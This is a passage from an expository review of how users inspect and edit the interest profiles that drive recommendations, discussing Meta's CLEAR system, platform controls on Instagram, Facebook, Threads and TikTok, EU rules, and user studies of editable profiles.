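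Radlinski and colleagues cite early document-filtering systems whose users could edit their profiles but failed to improve the results. They suspect this was partly because the profiles consisted of keywords, and think the question of whether editing helps is worth revisiting with modern language models.

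## Making an edit take effect on a large platform

Most laboratory tests of text edits checked whether an edit changed the order of a fixed list of films. A large platform has too many videos or posts to score each one whenever somebody opens the app, so it recommends in stages, and an edit can fail at any of them.

Suppose the listener who wants to get to know opera adds the word to their interest profile on a video platform, and the platform stores it correctly. Several things still have to happen before they see any opera:

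1. **Find candidates.** A fast program picks 1,000 videos for closer examination, mostly because they resemble what the listener has watched before. If none of them is about opera, the edit has no effect.
2. **Rank them.** Suppose the platform adds 20 opera videos to the candidates. A slower model predicts how much the listener will enjoy each candidate. It has no evidence about opera, so it gives these videos a score of 0.2, while the fiftieth-best candidate scores 0.5. A listener who watches fifty videos that evening sees no opera.
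3. **Place them.** A bonus of 0.2 for opera raises the scores to 0.4, which is still too low. The platform can get around this by reserving a position near the top for an opera video, whatever its score.
4. **Supply more later.** The listener enjoys the video, but one video is little evidence against years of other viewing. Unless the platform looks for opera again the next day, the topic may vanish.

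Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a similar sequence for Facebook, in which the system uses signals about public content to predict what a person will find valuable, then ranks the content accordingly.

Removing an interest is in one respect harder than adding one. The platform needs only one route to bring opera videos into the feed, but to keep out videos about an illness it has to block every route, including those that pick a video because people with similar histories watched it.

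### How CLEAR stores interests and edits

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta carries edits through these stages on Instagram and Facebook. CLEAR adds a readable list of interests to Meta's existing recommender without replacing its hidden models. Instagram users can read and change part of this list on a page called Your Algorithm.

A language model first reads a condensed record of the person's recent activity and proposes interests in ordinary words. CLEAR then runs two searches of the person's history for events that support each proposed interest. One compares the wording of the interest with the content of the videos, and the other uses embeddings that reflect which videos appeal to the same people.

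An interest needs at least three supporting events to stay on the list. The events also help CLEAR find duplicates. If the same five recordings support both "jazz" and "bebop" for one listener, the second entry adds nothing, but another listener's history may support the two separately. The order of the list depends on factors such as how recent the events are and what the person did.

An inferred interest can expire when the evidence for it fades, but one that a person adds in CLEAR stays until they change it. CLEAR stores people's edits separately from the language model's output and gives the edits precedence, so later inferences cannot restore an interest that someone removed. This corresponds to a Personis resolver that puts explicit statements first.

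People can add an interest without any evidence that they already have it, as someone who wants to start listening to opera would need to. Entries must still follow Meta's content policies, and the app shows an error message if it rejects one.

### From the profile to the feed

CLEAR has four ways of finding videos for an interest:

- **Text search.** It searches for the name of the interest and for several rewordings that take the person's profile into account.
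- **Past behaviour.** It starts from the events that support the interest and looks for videos that appeal to the same people.
- **Embeddings.** It looks for the videos whose embeddings are closest to that of the interest.
- **Generative retrieval.** A generative model produces candidates for this particular person and interest.

The search based on past behaviour accepts a video only if it is on topic and close to the supporting events. This could help the electrical engineer with her "transformer" problem, because a lecture on language models may match the word but is far from anything she has watched. A cooking clip popular among engineers may be close to her viewing, but it is off topic. A new interest such as opera has no supporting events, so CLEAR relies at first on the text search and the embeddings.

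The videos it finds join the ordinary candidates before ranking. For a limited time, CLEAR raises the scores of videos that match a newly added interest, and it can reserve a few of the top positions for them.

If the platform promoted every match, opera could soon dominate the feed. To prevent this, a separate model identifies which interest each recommended video matches, and CLEAR keeps a count for each interest. The count falls over time. Suppose it rises by 1 for every opera video shown and halves each day. Eight videos on Monday then leave a count of 4 on Tuesday and 2 on Wednesday. CLEAR promotes opera less while the count is high and looks for more opera videos once it has fallen far enough. The count includes opera videos from the ordinary recommender, so CLEAR does not add more when the feed already has plenty.

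None of this directly changes the hidden models. But the listener's reactions to the opera videos feed into those models like any other reactions, so the models may learn to recommend opera themselves. CLEAR can then count these recommendations towards the interest, and find extra videos again if the models stop recommending opera.

### An accurate list can still be incomplete

Meta had 393 users review a total of 7,261 interests shown in their profiles, and they rated about 88.5% as accurate, which leaves about two wrong entries per person. By comparison, participants in the film study by Balog and colleagues fully accepted only about half of the statements about them. A bare topic such as "jazz" is easier to get right than a detailed statement such as "You like action films, especially those with sword fights".

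When users rejected an interest, they most often said they had viewed the content without being personally interested in it (41% of rejections). Another 29% concerned passing interests, which would probably include the friend's illness, and 21% concerned topics that didn't interest them personally. Many of these entries evidently reflected real behaviour, so requiring more evidence would not reliably remove them.

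Demanding more evidence does remove many interests that belong on the list. To choose the threshold, Guo and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the filtered profiles against reference profiles that a language model had written:

| Supporting events required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 46.2% |
| At least one | 74.5% | 41.5% |
| At least three (Meta's choice) | 77.4% | 28.7% |

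Requiring three events instead of one raised precision by about 3 percentage points but lowered recall by nearly 13. Meta chose the stricter rule because it prioritized precision in the displayed profile. This spares people some puzzling entries, but it is a questionable trade-off for scrutability because missing entries are harder to notice than wrong ones. A language model produced the reference, so the 28.7% recall is not the share of people's true interests that the profile captures.

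A second benchmark tested the language models before any filtering. Its reference lists had been checked by people, who confirmed some proposed interests and added missing ones. Meta's specialised model, with 3 billion parameters, did slightly better than Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first ten interests. About 81% of the Meta model's ten were correct. They covered 29% of the reference list on average, though ten entries can't cover everything if a person has around thirty interests.

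Over the whole profile, Gemini's combined score for precision and recall was 0.71, against 0.55. However, in an earlier comparison, it cost about 216 times as much to run as a model with 3 billion parameters. Cost therefore partly limits how complete profiles can be for hundreds of millions of people.

CLEAR's matching method linked 54.4% of the events in people's histories to at least one interest on the filtered list. The hidden models can also learn from the rest, and if they draw a wrong conclusion from those events, people have no entry to correct. Your Algorithm also shows only the highest-ranked part of the list.

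Meta's policy checks could hide some of the entries that people most want to correct. CLEAR marks interests for sensitivity and applies the checks to both the interests it infers and those that users add. If the checks kept an illness out of the profile, the news reader would not have to see it listed, which could be unpleasant. But the hidden models could still recommend articles about it because of the thirty the reader had already read, and the reader would have no entry to delete.

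### How often requested topics arrive

To measure steerability in everyday use, Guo and colleagues checked whether people who added interests on Instagram received a matching video for each one later the same day. On average, they received one for 79.6% of the interests they added. Someone who added "opera" and "painting" and got one video about opera and none about painting would score 50%. The average includes only people who watched more than ten videos after the edit.

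A single matching video is a weak test of whether an edit took effect. For 82.6% of eligible users with at least one added interest, matching videos made up 5% or more of their recommendations. This count includes ordinary recommendations on the same topics, so some of these videos would have appeared anyway.

CLEAR's own model determines what counts as a match, so the researchers used a separate AI model to check samples of these videos. That model examined the videos themselves instead of relying on captions, and rated 87.2% of the recommendations as on topic. On 137 test cases, versions of that model agreed with people 93% to 98% of the time.

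An experiment then measured how much each part of the system contributed. The researchers randomly assigned users to the normal system or to one of four versions, each of which lacked one more part than the version before. The losses show how much the share of new interests with a matching video on the same day fell at each step:

| Order of removal | Part removed | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
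| 1 | Higher scores for new interests | 8.7 |
| 2 | Reserved top positions | 11.1 |
| 3 | Filters for unwanted content | No measurable change |
| 4 | Searches for matching candidates | 13.7 |
| | **All parts** | **33.5** |

The filters made no difference because their purpose is to keep videos out. The other three parts all contributed substantially, which supports the argument that finding, ranking and placing items each need attention. Among the first 16 videos people saw, each of the three accounted for 12 to 13 points.

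Guo and colleagues point out that this split depends on the order of removal. They removed the searches after the higher scores and reserved positions, so the videos that the searches found were already being ranked by their ordinary scores. If they had removed the searches first, the other parts would have had fewer videos to promote, and the searches might have accounted for more of the loss.

Even with all the parts removed, about 46% of new interests got a matching video the same day (79.6 minus 33.5). This is a rough estimate because the two studies used slightly different definitions. People often add topics that the recommender already serves to some extent, so the average may overstate how well CLEAR handles an unfamiliar interest such as opera.

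Two further experiments concerned what happens after the first day. In one, CLEAR stopped ignoring interests because of their age and gave priority to those that had recently received the fewest videos. The share of active interests for which the person watched a matching video for at least three seconds rose by 8.3% in relative terms. In the other, Meta updated the running counts in real time instead of once a day and set stronger limits on repetition, which led to a 15.4% drop in its measure of days when one topic flooded the feed.

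### How often unwanted topics return

CLEAR removes candidates in the same group of videos as a suppressed interest, but misses similar videos in other groups. For example, after the news reader removes the illness from their interests, a video about a miracle diet for patients might still be recommended because it is grouped with cooking videos.

Guo and colleagues tested an addition that lowers the rank of ordinary recommendations if they are similar to a suppressed interest. They measured the share of suppressed interests that still appeared in people's recommendations. Compared with the filter alone, the addition reduced this share by 11.8% on the same day, 21.8% after a week, 15.3% after two weeks and 24.0% after four weeks.

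These are relative reductions, and the paper does not report how often the interests returned under the filter alone. If 50 of every 100 suppressed interests came back on the same day, the addition would have cut that to about 44; if only 10 did, to about 9. People would consider the first system broken and the second fairly reliable. The measure is also strict in one way, because it counts interests rather than videos, so a topic that fell from twenty videos a day to one would still count as having returned.

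Mozilla's 2022 test of YouTube's buttons included a control group whose button did nothing, so it could estimate each option's total effect. The CLEAR experiment instead compared two working filters. A control group like Mozilla's would show Instagram's users how much effect a removal has.

Removing a topic from recommendations is harder than adding one, which seriously limits scrutability. A platform can guarantee that opera appears by reserving positions for it, but it has no equally simple way to keep out everything related to an illness. Meta's most detailed results concern requests for more of something, while the reader with the illness and the shopper with the gift both want less.

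### More likes and less viewing time

People's reactions to the videos they had asked for were mixed. Among Instagram users with at least one added interest, the researchers compared recommendations that matched an added interest with all their others:

| Reaction | Matching an added interest | Other recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Like rate | 11.55% | 9.90% |
| Positive taps on content controls for each negative one | 6.44 | 2.95 |
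| Skipped within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points higher | |
| Viewing time per recommendation | 10% lower | |

This comparison was not an experiment, so it can't show what caused the differences. One plausible reason for the extra skips is that the hidden models have little information about which opera videos a newcomer will enjoy, and the reserved positions may include videos that would otherwise rank too low to appear. People may also give a video a like because it matches what they asked for, or because they want more like it.

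Instagram's search results offer another comparison, since people who search have also said what they want. Matching recommendations drew 1.9 times as many likes as videos people watched through search. The recommendations' skip rate was 8.4 percentage points lower, and people watched them for 26% longer.

The lower viewing time could give a platform that measures success by time spent a reason to weaken the control, even if people like it and it gives them exactly what they ask for. Users would not see this change in their interest profile, because the stored edit would look the same.

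### The controls people had in 2026

Instagram introduced Your Algorithm for Reels, its short videos, in December 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. The feature shows people an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations (Instagram, *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025). They can ask for more or less of a topic or type in a new one, and the change applies to all three parts of the app.

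Posts that Instagram recommends because of a listed interest carry a label such as "From Running". Tapping it leads to similar posts or to the person's preferences. The label makes it easy to check whether a post matches the interest and to make a correction. It is less clear how reliably the label shows why the post was recommended. CLEAR can match a video to "running" even if the ordinary recommender supplied it. If Instagram labels such videos too, someone could remove "running" and still get the same kind of video.

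A reporter who tried the feature for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* (2026) was surprised at how quickly the recommendations seemed to adjust. However, Instagram had labelled a skiing clip "snowboarding", which illustrates the familiar problem that users can edit their own interests but not the description of a video. The controls also did not allow requests for fewer ads.

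**Facebook** has a version of Your Algorithm with an automatically generated list of interests. In October 2026 it added a way to make requests in ordinary language, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026), a report for the trade site Social Media Today. The app may also ask people who press "Interested" or "Not interested" what they liked or disliked about the post. This makes rejecting a single item less ambiguous, because the news reader could explain that they are tired of reading about the illness, not of the newspaper.

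Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) introduced these buttons as "Show more" and "Show less", and Meta later renamed them.

The Dear Algo feature on Threads, Meta's text-based network, lets people change their feed for three days. They publish a post that begins "Dear Algo" and name what they want to see more or less of. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) gives the examples of people following a live basketball game or avoiding posts about a television series they haven't caught up on. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds.

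Dear Algo gives people a form of control without showing them an interest profile, since they see only their own request. The request is also public, so the news reader would have to tell everyone on Threads that they had been getting too many posts about a particular disease.

**TikTok** lets people adjust how often they see videos on more than ten popular topics, such as travel and sports. TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) states that these settings "won't eliminate any topics entirely". People who want to exclude something can use keyword filters. An optional AI-powered setting extends the filters to similar words, and the app shows which extra words it is filtering.

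Showing people the extra words a keyword filter blocks is useful, because a filter for the name of a disease might otherwise block a local hospital's videos without the person knowing why. But TikTok writes the menu of topics, and people enter the keywords themselves. Neither control shows what TikTok has inferred about them, so they have to work out from their feed what needs correcting.

In Meta's apps, the available controls also vary with where people live and what device they use, according to the company's *User Control*.

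### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Suppose a recovering gambler removes "sports betting" from their interests, then slips a month later and spends an evening watching betting videos. The entry stays out of CLEAR's stored profile, no matter how many they watch.

The feed is harder to predict because the hidden models still learn from that evening. CLEAR's filters then have to hold back recommendations that those models now rank higher. Guo and colleagues do not report testing this. The nearest evidence is the TikTok experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, in which resumed viewing sometimes brought a rejected topic back.

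If a listener adds opera as an interest but then skips every opera video, "opera" stays in their profile, but its ranking bonus expires. CLEAR also applies a threshold based on recent views before it looks for fresh videos for older interests. "Opera" could therefore stay on the list long after opera videos have disappeared from the feed, and the listener might think the control had failed.

Facebook similarly limits the extra weight it gives new interests, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Trattner reports that Facebook can change its recommendations within the same session, but that Meta says it combines the instructions with existing signals. People cannot tell from this description whether "no more of this" overrides their clicks or is only weighed against them.

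Platforms have good reasons to give behaviour some weight alongside users' edits. When Meta introduced its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, it acknowledged that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see fewer like it. Both responses can be sincere, because someone may enjoy each celebrity clip and still think they watch too many. A person who adds opera to their interests and then skips all of it has probably lost interest, and few people would want the app to keep recommending it.

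Trattner proposes that an instruction's effect depend on what the person asked for. If someone asks for less of a topic, the app could adapt to their later behaviour, as long as it explained this. A pause or removal should last for its stated time unless the person deliberately changes it, and reading one related article should not end it. He would also keep the accounts people have chosen to follow and let them find the topic through search.

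On this view, the gambler's removal should remain in effect despite the bad evening. But people forget permanent removals. Someone who removed "babies" during a painful year may wonder much later, as a new parent, why they never see anything on the subject. A dated list of removed interests would help, as would occasionally asking users whether they still want those interests removed.

A full reset avoids the conflict but doesn't resolve it. Instagram lets people clear their recommendations, but Trattner points out that it then starts learning from their behaviour again. The gambler would lose every useful preference and could still rebuild the unwanted one in an evening.

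The figures for CLEAR all come from Meta. Outside tests could establish what happens in practice. Trattner proposes checking whether an excluded topic returns early, whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline, and whether people understand what replaces it. Studies by Mozilla and by Kaplan and colleagues show that outsiders can do part of this work with volunteers or automated accounts, but they tested buttons on single videos.

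### What European law requires

European Union law gives people some information and some choices, but no general right to an editable interest profile. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, as Trattner summarises it, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how people can influence them. A platform that offers several ways of ordering content must make that choice directly accessible. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one option for each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Choosing that option stops a mistaken interest from affecting recommendations, but it does the same to every correct one. Neither article requires a platform to offer a full reset. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the 1995 directive that Kay cited, lets people obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds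 about them (article 15) and have inaccurate data corrected (article 16). These rights can extend to inferred interests, but they do not oblige a company to build a page like Your Algorithm or to prove that a correction changed the feed. It is debatable whether "oncology" is inaccurate data about someone who has read thirty articles on the subject. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closer to scrutability by recommending permanent resets and feedback with swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when assessing whether platforms meet their duties to protect minors.

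## What happens when people inspect and correct their profiles

Meta's logs show how often a requested topic reached people's feeds, but not whether people understood their profiles, noticed mistakes in them or were better off after correcting them. Researchers have to watch or question people as they use the tools to find this out. Most studies cover just part of the process, and their results depend heavily on what they measure.

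### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers usually measure scrutability with a questionnaire. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), for example, asks people whether they have "effective and direct means" to correct the system when it misclassifies something. In *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (2024), Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues reviewed 124 papers that tested explanations on users, and noticed that those claiming to evaluate scrutability had actually measured how much control people felt they had.

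Researchers can also set people a task, such as finding and removing a wrong interest, and count how many succeed. The evaluation of Tutor3 came close to this. Researchers can also compare the quality of the recommendations before and after people make corrections. Balog and colleagues did this and found no significant improvement.

Suppose three news services have each wrongly added an illness to the profiles of 100 readers. These invented results show how the measures can disagree:

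| Service | Readers who feel able to correct mistakes | Readers who delete the illness | Relevant articles in their top ten, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short profile that has no effect on the ranking | 85 | 90 | 6 and 6 |
| Long keyword list that determines the ranking | 30 | 40 | 6 and 8 |
| Short profile that files the illness under "health", along with the local hospital | 85 | 90 | 6 and 5 |

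The second service does worst on the questionnaire and the task, but it is the only one where correcting the profile improves the recommendations. Even there, the average improvement across all 100 readers would be only 0.8 articles, because 60 of them never delete the illness from their profiles.

The choice of participants also limits what these studies can show. Wardatzky and colleagues found that researchers mostly recruited people through crowdsourcing platforms and universities, and that average ages were usually between 20 and 40. Of the 7,646 participants whose country was clear from the papers, 3,381 lived in the United States.

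### Seeing and adjusting a music recommender

Knijnenburg and colleagues relied mainly on questionnaires in the music recommendation experiment described earlier. Some participants adjusted the weights of friends or bands before seeing their recommendations as a list or a graph. The recommender scored each artist by adding up the weights of the participant's friends who liked that artist. Friends whose tastes overlapped more with the participant's started with higher weights.

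Adjusting friends' weights raised people's reported understanding of the system by 0.58 standard deviations compared with adjusting nothing. Adjusting bands' weights raised it by 0.39, though this effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The graph raised satisfaction with the system by 0.41 standard deviations.

People who felt they understood the system also tended to feel more in control, and those who felt in control thought better of the recommendations. Knijnenburg and colleagues interpret this as understanding leading to a sense of control, which in turn leads to satisfaction. However, they randomly assigned only the interfaces and asked about all these feelings afterwards, so the experiment cannot establish that the feelings caused one another in that order.

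Ratings of the recommended artists changed much less. On a five-star scale, the average was 3.27 for people who adjusted nothing, 3.15 for those who adjusted bands and 3.38 for those who adjusted friends. The paper reports a significant difference only between the last two groups. Adjusting bands may therefore have helped people feel they understood the system without leading to artists they liked more.

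Unexpectedly, people who saw the graph also said they already knew more of the recommended artists, although the graph didn't affect which artists the system chose. Seeing a friend's name may have reminded them of hearing a band, or they may have felt they ought to know a band their friends liked. People who knew more of the artists also felt more in control, so people can feel more in control for reasons unrelated to what they can change.

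Participants could not change the weights after seeing the recommendations, so the experiment did not test whether they could fix a mistake. Knijnenburg and colleagues left scrutability to future work.

### Teaching people how a recommender works

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tested people's understanding instead of just asking about it. They built AuPair, an internet radio service that played music by artists similar to one the listener had named. Listeners could rate a song, complain that it was too mellow, or tell a station to prefer or avoid music with descriptions such as "garage rock".

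All 62 participants had a 15-minute introduction to the controls. Thirty of them, chosen at random, also spent 15 minutes learning how AuPair worked, including how it calculated the similarity between artists and where its descriptive words came from. Everyone then used the service as they liked for several days.

At the start and end of the study, participants answered six questions about which of four actions would best achieve a given goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. Each correct answer counted as +1 and each wrong one as −1, multiplied by the participant's confidence level from 1 to 4. Someone with four correct answers at level 3 and two wrong ones at level 2 would score 12 − 4 = 8, out of a maximum of 24.

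The group that had learned how AuPair worked scored significantly higher both times. Neither group's score changed significantly between the two tests, so using the service did not teach people how it worked. But the untaught group's confidence in their understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, close to the taught group's 5.3. This is a problem for studies that measure understanding only by asking people whether they understand.

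The lesson did not clearly help people get the music they wanted, since the two groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the playlists. People whose scores improved most during the study were more likely to say that adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort, but the improvement explained only 7% of the variation in their answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction narrowly missed significance. Kulesza and colleagues overstate these results when they write that these people were significantly more likely to make the recommender work to their satisfaction.

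AuPair's small catalogue may have hidden some of the benefit. It had about 5,300 artists, compared with more than 80,000 on the radio service Pandora, so AuPair might have had nothing suitable to play even when a user gave it a good instruction.

The lesson may also have made people more willing to experiment. By the end, 22 of the 30 people who received it were more confident about using unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the 32 who did not. This could matter for scrutability because people who fear making their recommendations worse may never edit their profiles.

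AuPair's listeners adjusted stations they had set up themselves; they did not correct interests the system had inferred. The study therefore shows that people can quickly learn what their instructions do, but not that they would notice a false entry in a profile.

### When edits made the news worse

*Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) tested whether editing a profile improves recommendations. Their system, YourNews, took 100 keywords from the articles a person had opened and ranked other articles by their cosine similarity to these keywords. Users could see the keywords, with the most important in larger type, and could remove any of them or add new ones. Each edit immediately changed the list of articles.

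Ten graduate students acted as analysts gathering news on two assigned topics, school security and food contamination. Each student used YourNews with an editable profile for one topic and with a hidden profile for the other.

The students did worse with the editable profile on average. When they could edit the profile, 75% of the articles they chose for their reports were relevant, compared with 87% when it was hidden. They also covered fewer of the main events. The recommendations themselves were significantly less relevant, and these are the results for the five students who edited their profiles on school security:

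| Keywords added | Keywords removed | Share of the top 20 articles that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.943 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.838 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.304 |

The more keywords students changed, the worse their recommendations were. This pattern was much weaker for food contamination. Removing keywords seemed to do more harm than adding them, perhaps because people could not foresee everything a keyword affected. For example, a student with no interest in policing might remove "police" and push down reports of school shootings that often used the word.

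Other explanations are possible. Students with poor recommendations had more reason to edit their profiles, so the poor results may have caused some of the edits. YourNews also kept recommending articles that repeated what students had already read, and Ahn and colleagues suspect that some students removed keywords to get rid of them. The study counted these repeats as relevant, so an edit that did what the student wanted could have lowered the score.

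The students were also working on assigned topics that did not particularly interest them, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when people correct a mistake about their own interests.

Waern (2004) found that people's edits tended to improve poor profiles but harm good ones, and that people could not tell which kind they had. Ahn and colleagues had hoped that immediate results would solve this problem in YourNews, but they did not. In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky also advised caution after studying another editable news profile, though the two studies are not fully independent because Brusilovsky worked on both systems.

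Editing keywords can help as well as harm. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment in which people searching for documents did 15% better when they could see and change the terms the system had added to their search.

People also seem to know their own tastes fairly well. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the film site MovieLens asked its members to guess how they would rate films they had not seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that these guesses predicted their later ratings better than the site's recommender did. The comparison covers only films that people went on to rate, and guessing may have influenced the rating. Still, it suggests that YourNews users had less trouble knowing what they liked than predicting what changing the keywords would do.

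### Recognising oneself in a text profile

People might find a written description easier to judge than keywords. But *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* studied music listeners and found that their approval of a description was a poor guide to how well it worked.

In this study, 64 employees of the streaming service Deezer each rated how well 17 short profiles matched their taste. Three language models wrote twelve of the profiles from the person's own listening over periods ranging from 30 days to a year. The other five described other people. Participants generally rated their own profiles higher, so they could recognise themselves to some extent.

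The researchers then used each profile to rank ten songs the person had listened to among 1,000 they had not. For two of the three models, profiles with higher ratings produced slightly better rankings. DeepSeek's profiles showed no such link.

One reason for the mismatch may be the period the profiles covered. Longer periods led to better rankings for two of the models, partly because the test songs came from the whole year, but listeners did not rate these profiles significantly higher. Their ratings depended more on which model wrote the profile. Some preferred profiles that named artists they listened to, and Llama's profiles often did so despite instructions not to focus on names.

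Participants' comments also show the limits of asking people to approve a profile. One estimated that about 20% of the time, the profile picked out a genre they did not care about, just because they had often played a single track or artist in it. The same person said it left out genres they loved but seldom streamed, mainly because they did not know how to find good tracks. Another could not judge statements about artists' countries of origin because they did not know where all the artists came from.

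The researchers suggest that a service could use one profile for display and another for recommendations. This might suit both the listener and the ranking algorithm, but it would undermine scrutability. The displayed profile would become a justification for the recommendations, and correcting it would not change them unless the service also changed the other profile.

### Few people look at explanations

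A company might object that these questions hardly matter if most people never open their profiles. *Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?* (ter Hoeve, Heruer and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence for this view from Blendle, a Dutch service that recommends newspaper and magazine articles.

The researchers first emailed a survey to 541 Blendle users. Of the 120 who replied, 65 said they would find it useful to know why Blendle had chosen an article for them, and another 24 said "somewhat". People who answer a survey about explanations may be unusually interested in them.

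The researchers then randomly divided all of Blendle's users into two groups for 24 days. One group could move the pointer over a small "i" icon to see a reason, such as "Because you are interested in" a certain topic. Users in this group opened 0.33% more articles on average, a difference that was not significant.

Few people used the icon, and only 9.8% of the group ever saw a reason. If reasons had led these people to open 5% more articles, the group's average would have risen by only about 0.5%. The difference between the groups often varied by much more than that from day to day, so the test cannot show whether reasons affect the people who read them. Ter Hoeve and colleagues acknowledge that a more prominent design might have produced a different result.

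The opening rate would also be a poor measure of scrutability, because a reader who learns that Blendle has misjudged their interests might sensibly open fewer articles. The reasons were justifications written for the test, which did not measure whether readers corrected anything.

A correction tool can be important even if few people use it. If 2% of readers have a distressing mistake in their profile and all of them remove it, the tool has helped everyone who badly needed it. The need may be more common than that, since Meta's own review of displayed interests implies about two wrong entries per person.

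People may also avoid these tools because they don't expect them to work. For *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people, mostly students and professionals in technology or design. Few had explored the settings of the services they used, and some had not expected the settings to help or could not find them. Nine tried to train their recommendations by deliberately changing what they clicked on or watched, while four avoided interacting with content so they would not leave traces. These people were already trying to correct their recommendations, but without seeing what the system had inferred.

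### Making correction easier

Wu and colleagues showed participants a clickable mock-up of TikTok with several new controls. People could use sliders to set how much the app relied on five kinds of data, such as their searches or their friends' activity, and another setting made it rely more on recent or on long-term behaviour. Icons on each video showed which kind of data had contributed most, and a diary recorded how the person's actions had changed their recommendations.

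Participants liked the last of these especially because it was easy to understand. One thought it could stop the app from overreacting to occasional clicks. Giving more weight to long-term behaviour might help the reader whose feed filled with content about an illness after two anxious weeks, because those weeks would count for less. However, any new interest the reader wanted to keep would also count for less, and they still wouldn't see the mistaken entry.

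When participants could keep only one feature, two tied for the most votes, with seven each. One mixed random videos into the feed, and the other saved groups of settings for different moods or purposes. The controls over data were less popular, although they came closer to showing people what their recommendations were based on. Many participants were tired of repetitive feeds and may have wanted variety more than accuracy.

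They also disagreed about how much detail to show. Some wanted scales from 0 to 100 instead of a few levels, but two were uneasy about such fine distinctions, which could make them feel "objectified". One doubted that people would bother with the icons while browsing. Suggestions for reducing the effort included showing a short explanation after someone likes a video and sending a monthly or yearly summary.

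Another way to reduce the effort is to give people a draft to correct, so they don't have to describe their tastes from scratch. *Co-Authoring the Self* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface where people reflect on their interests by writing a profile with an AI. However, people may accept a plausible draft without noticing what it leaves out.

Users don't need to put in much effort. In the experiment by Knijnenburg and colleagues, people with the graph spent only about seven seconds longer inspecting their recommendations. The lesson in AuPair took 15 minutes, which is reasonable for a tool someone uses at work but too long for most people opening a video app.

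The mock-up had no working recommender, so Wu and colleagues could study what people expected from the controls but not whether people would use them for months or get better recommendations.

### Does trust follow accuracy?

People often trust a system more when they can see and change what it uses to make recommendations. In the LIMEADE study, most people put more trust in the version that let them rate terms, even though its recommendations were no better. Wu and colleagues report that their controls helped people build trust, although they tested a mock-up that could not generate real recommendations.

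The Blendle survey suggests that an explanation's appearance can matter too. Participants rated whether a reason made them trust the algorithm, but the researchers had assigned the articles and reasons at random, regardless of reading history. Participants couldn't tell whether a reason was accurate, so their ratings could only reflect how convincing it seemed. A bar chart scored 3.50 out of 5 for trust, compared with 3.00 for a single short reason about something visible on the article's card, such as its topic, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

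The news study by Ahn and colleagues offers a more direct comparison of trust and accuracy. Students' average confidence that YourNews could find useful articles was 3.75 out of 5 with both the editable and the hidden profile, although the editable one gave worse recommendations. From the first session to the second, confidence rose from 3.5 to 4.0 with the editable profile and fell from 3.9 to 3.6 with the hidden one. (The paper describes the scale as running from 1 for "extremely" to 5 for "not at all", but its authors treat higher scores as more positive.)

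None of the differences in confidence between the two versions was significant, so the data don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that users trust editable systems more. More worryingly, students using the editable profile spent less than ten seconds on 54.6% of the articles they opened in the second session, up from 33.3% in the first. With the hidden profile, the share stayed at about 49%. Students seem to have kept following the recommendations even as more of them turned out to be useless.

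There is less evidence about when trust falls. Wu and colleagues found that seeing how the system used their data made some people more concerned about it. According to the Deezer study, listeners may lose trust if they do not recognise themselves in a profile, but the study did not measure trust. Wardatzky and colleagues cite research in which the effect of explanations on trust varied between participants from France, Japan and the United States.

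A direct test of whether trust depends on accuracy would randomly assign people profiles with few or many known mistakes, let some of them correct the mistakes, and vary the quality of the recommendations separately. If trust depended on accuracy, it would fall when people found mistakes and recover only when their corrections improved the recommendations. If trust rose whenever people could edit their profiles, a company could gain trust with a profile that had no effect on the recommendations.
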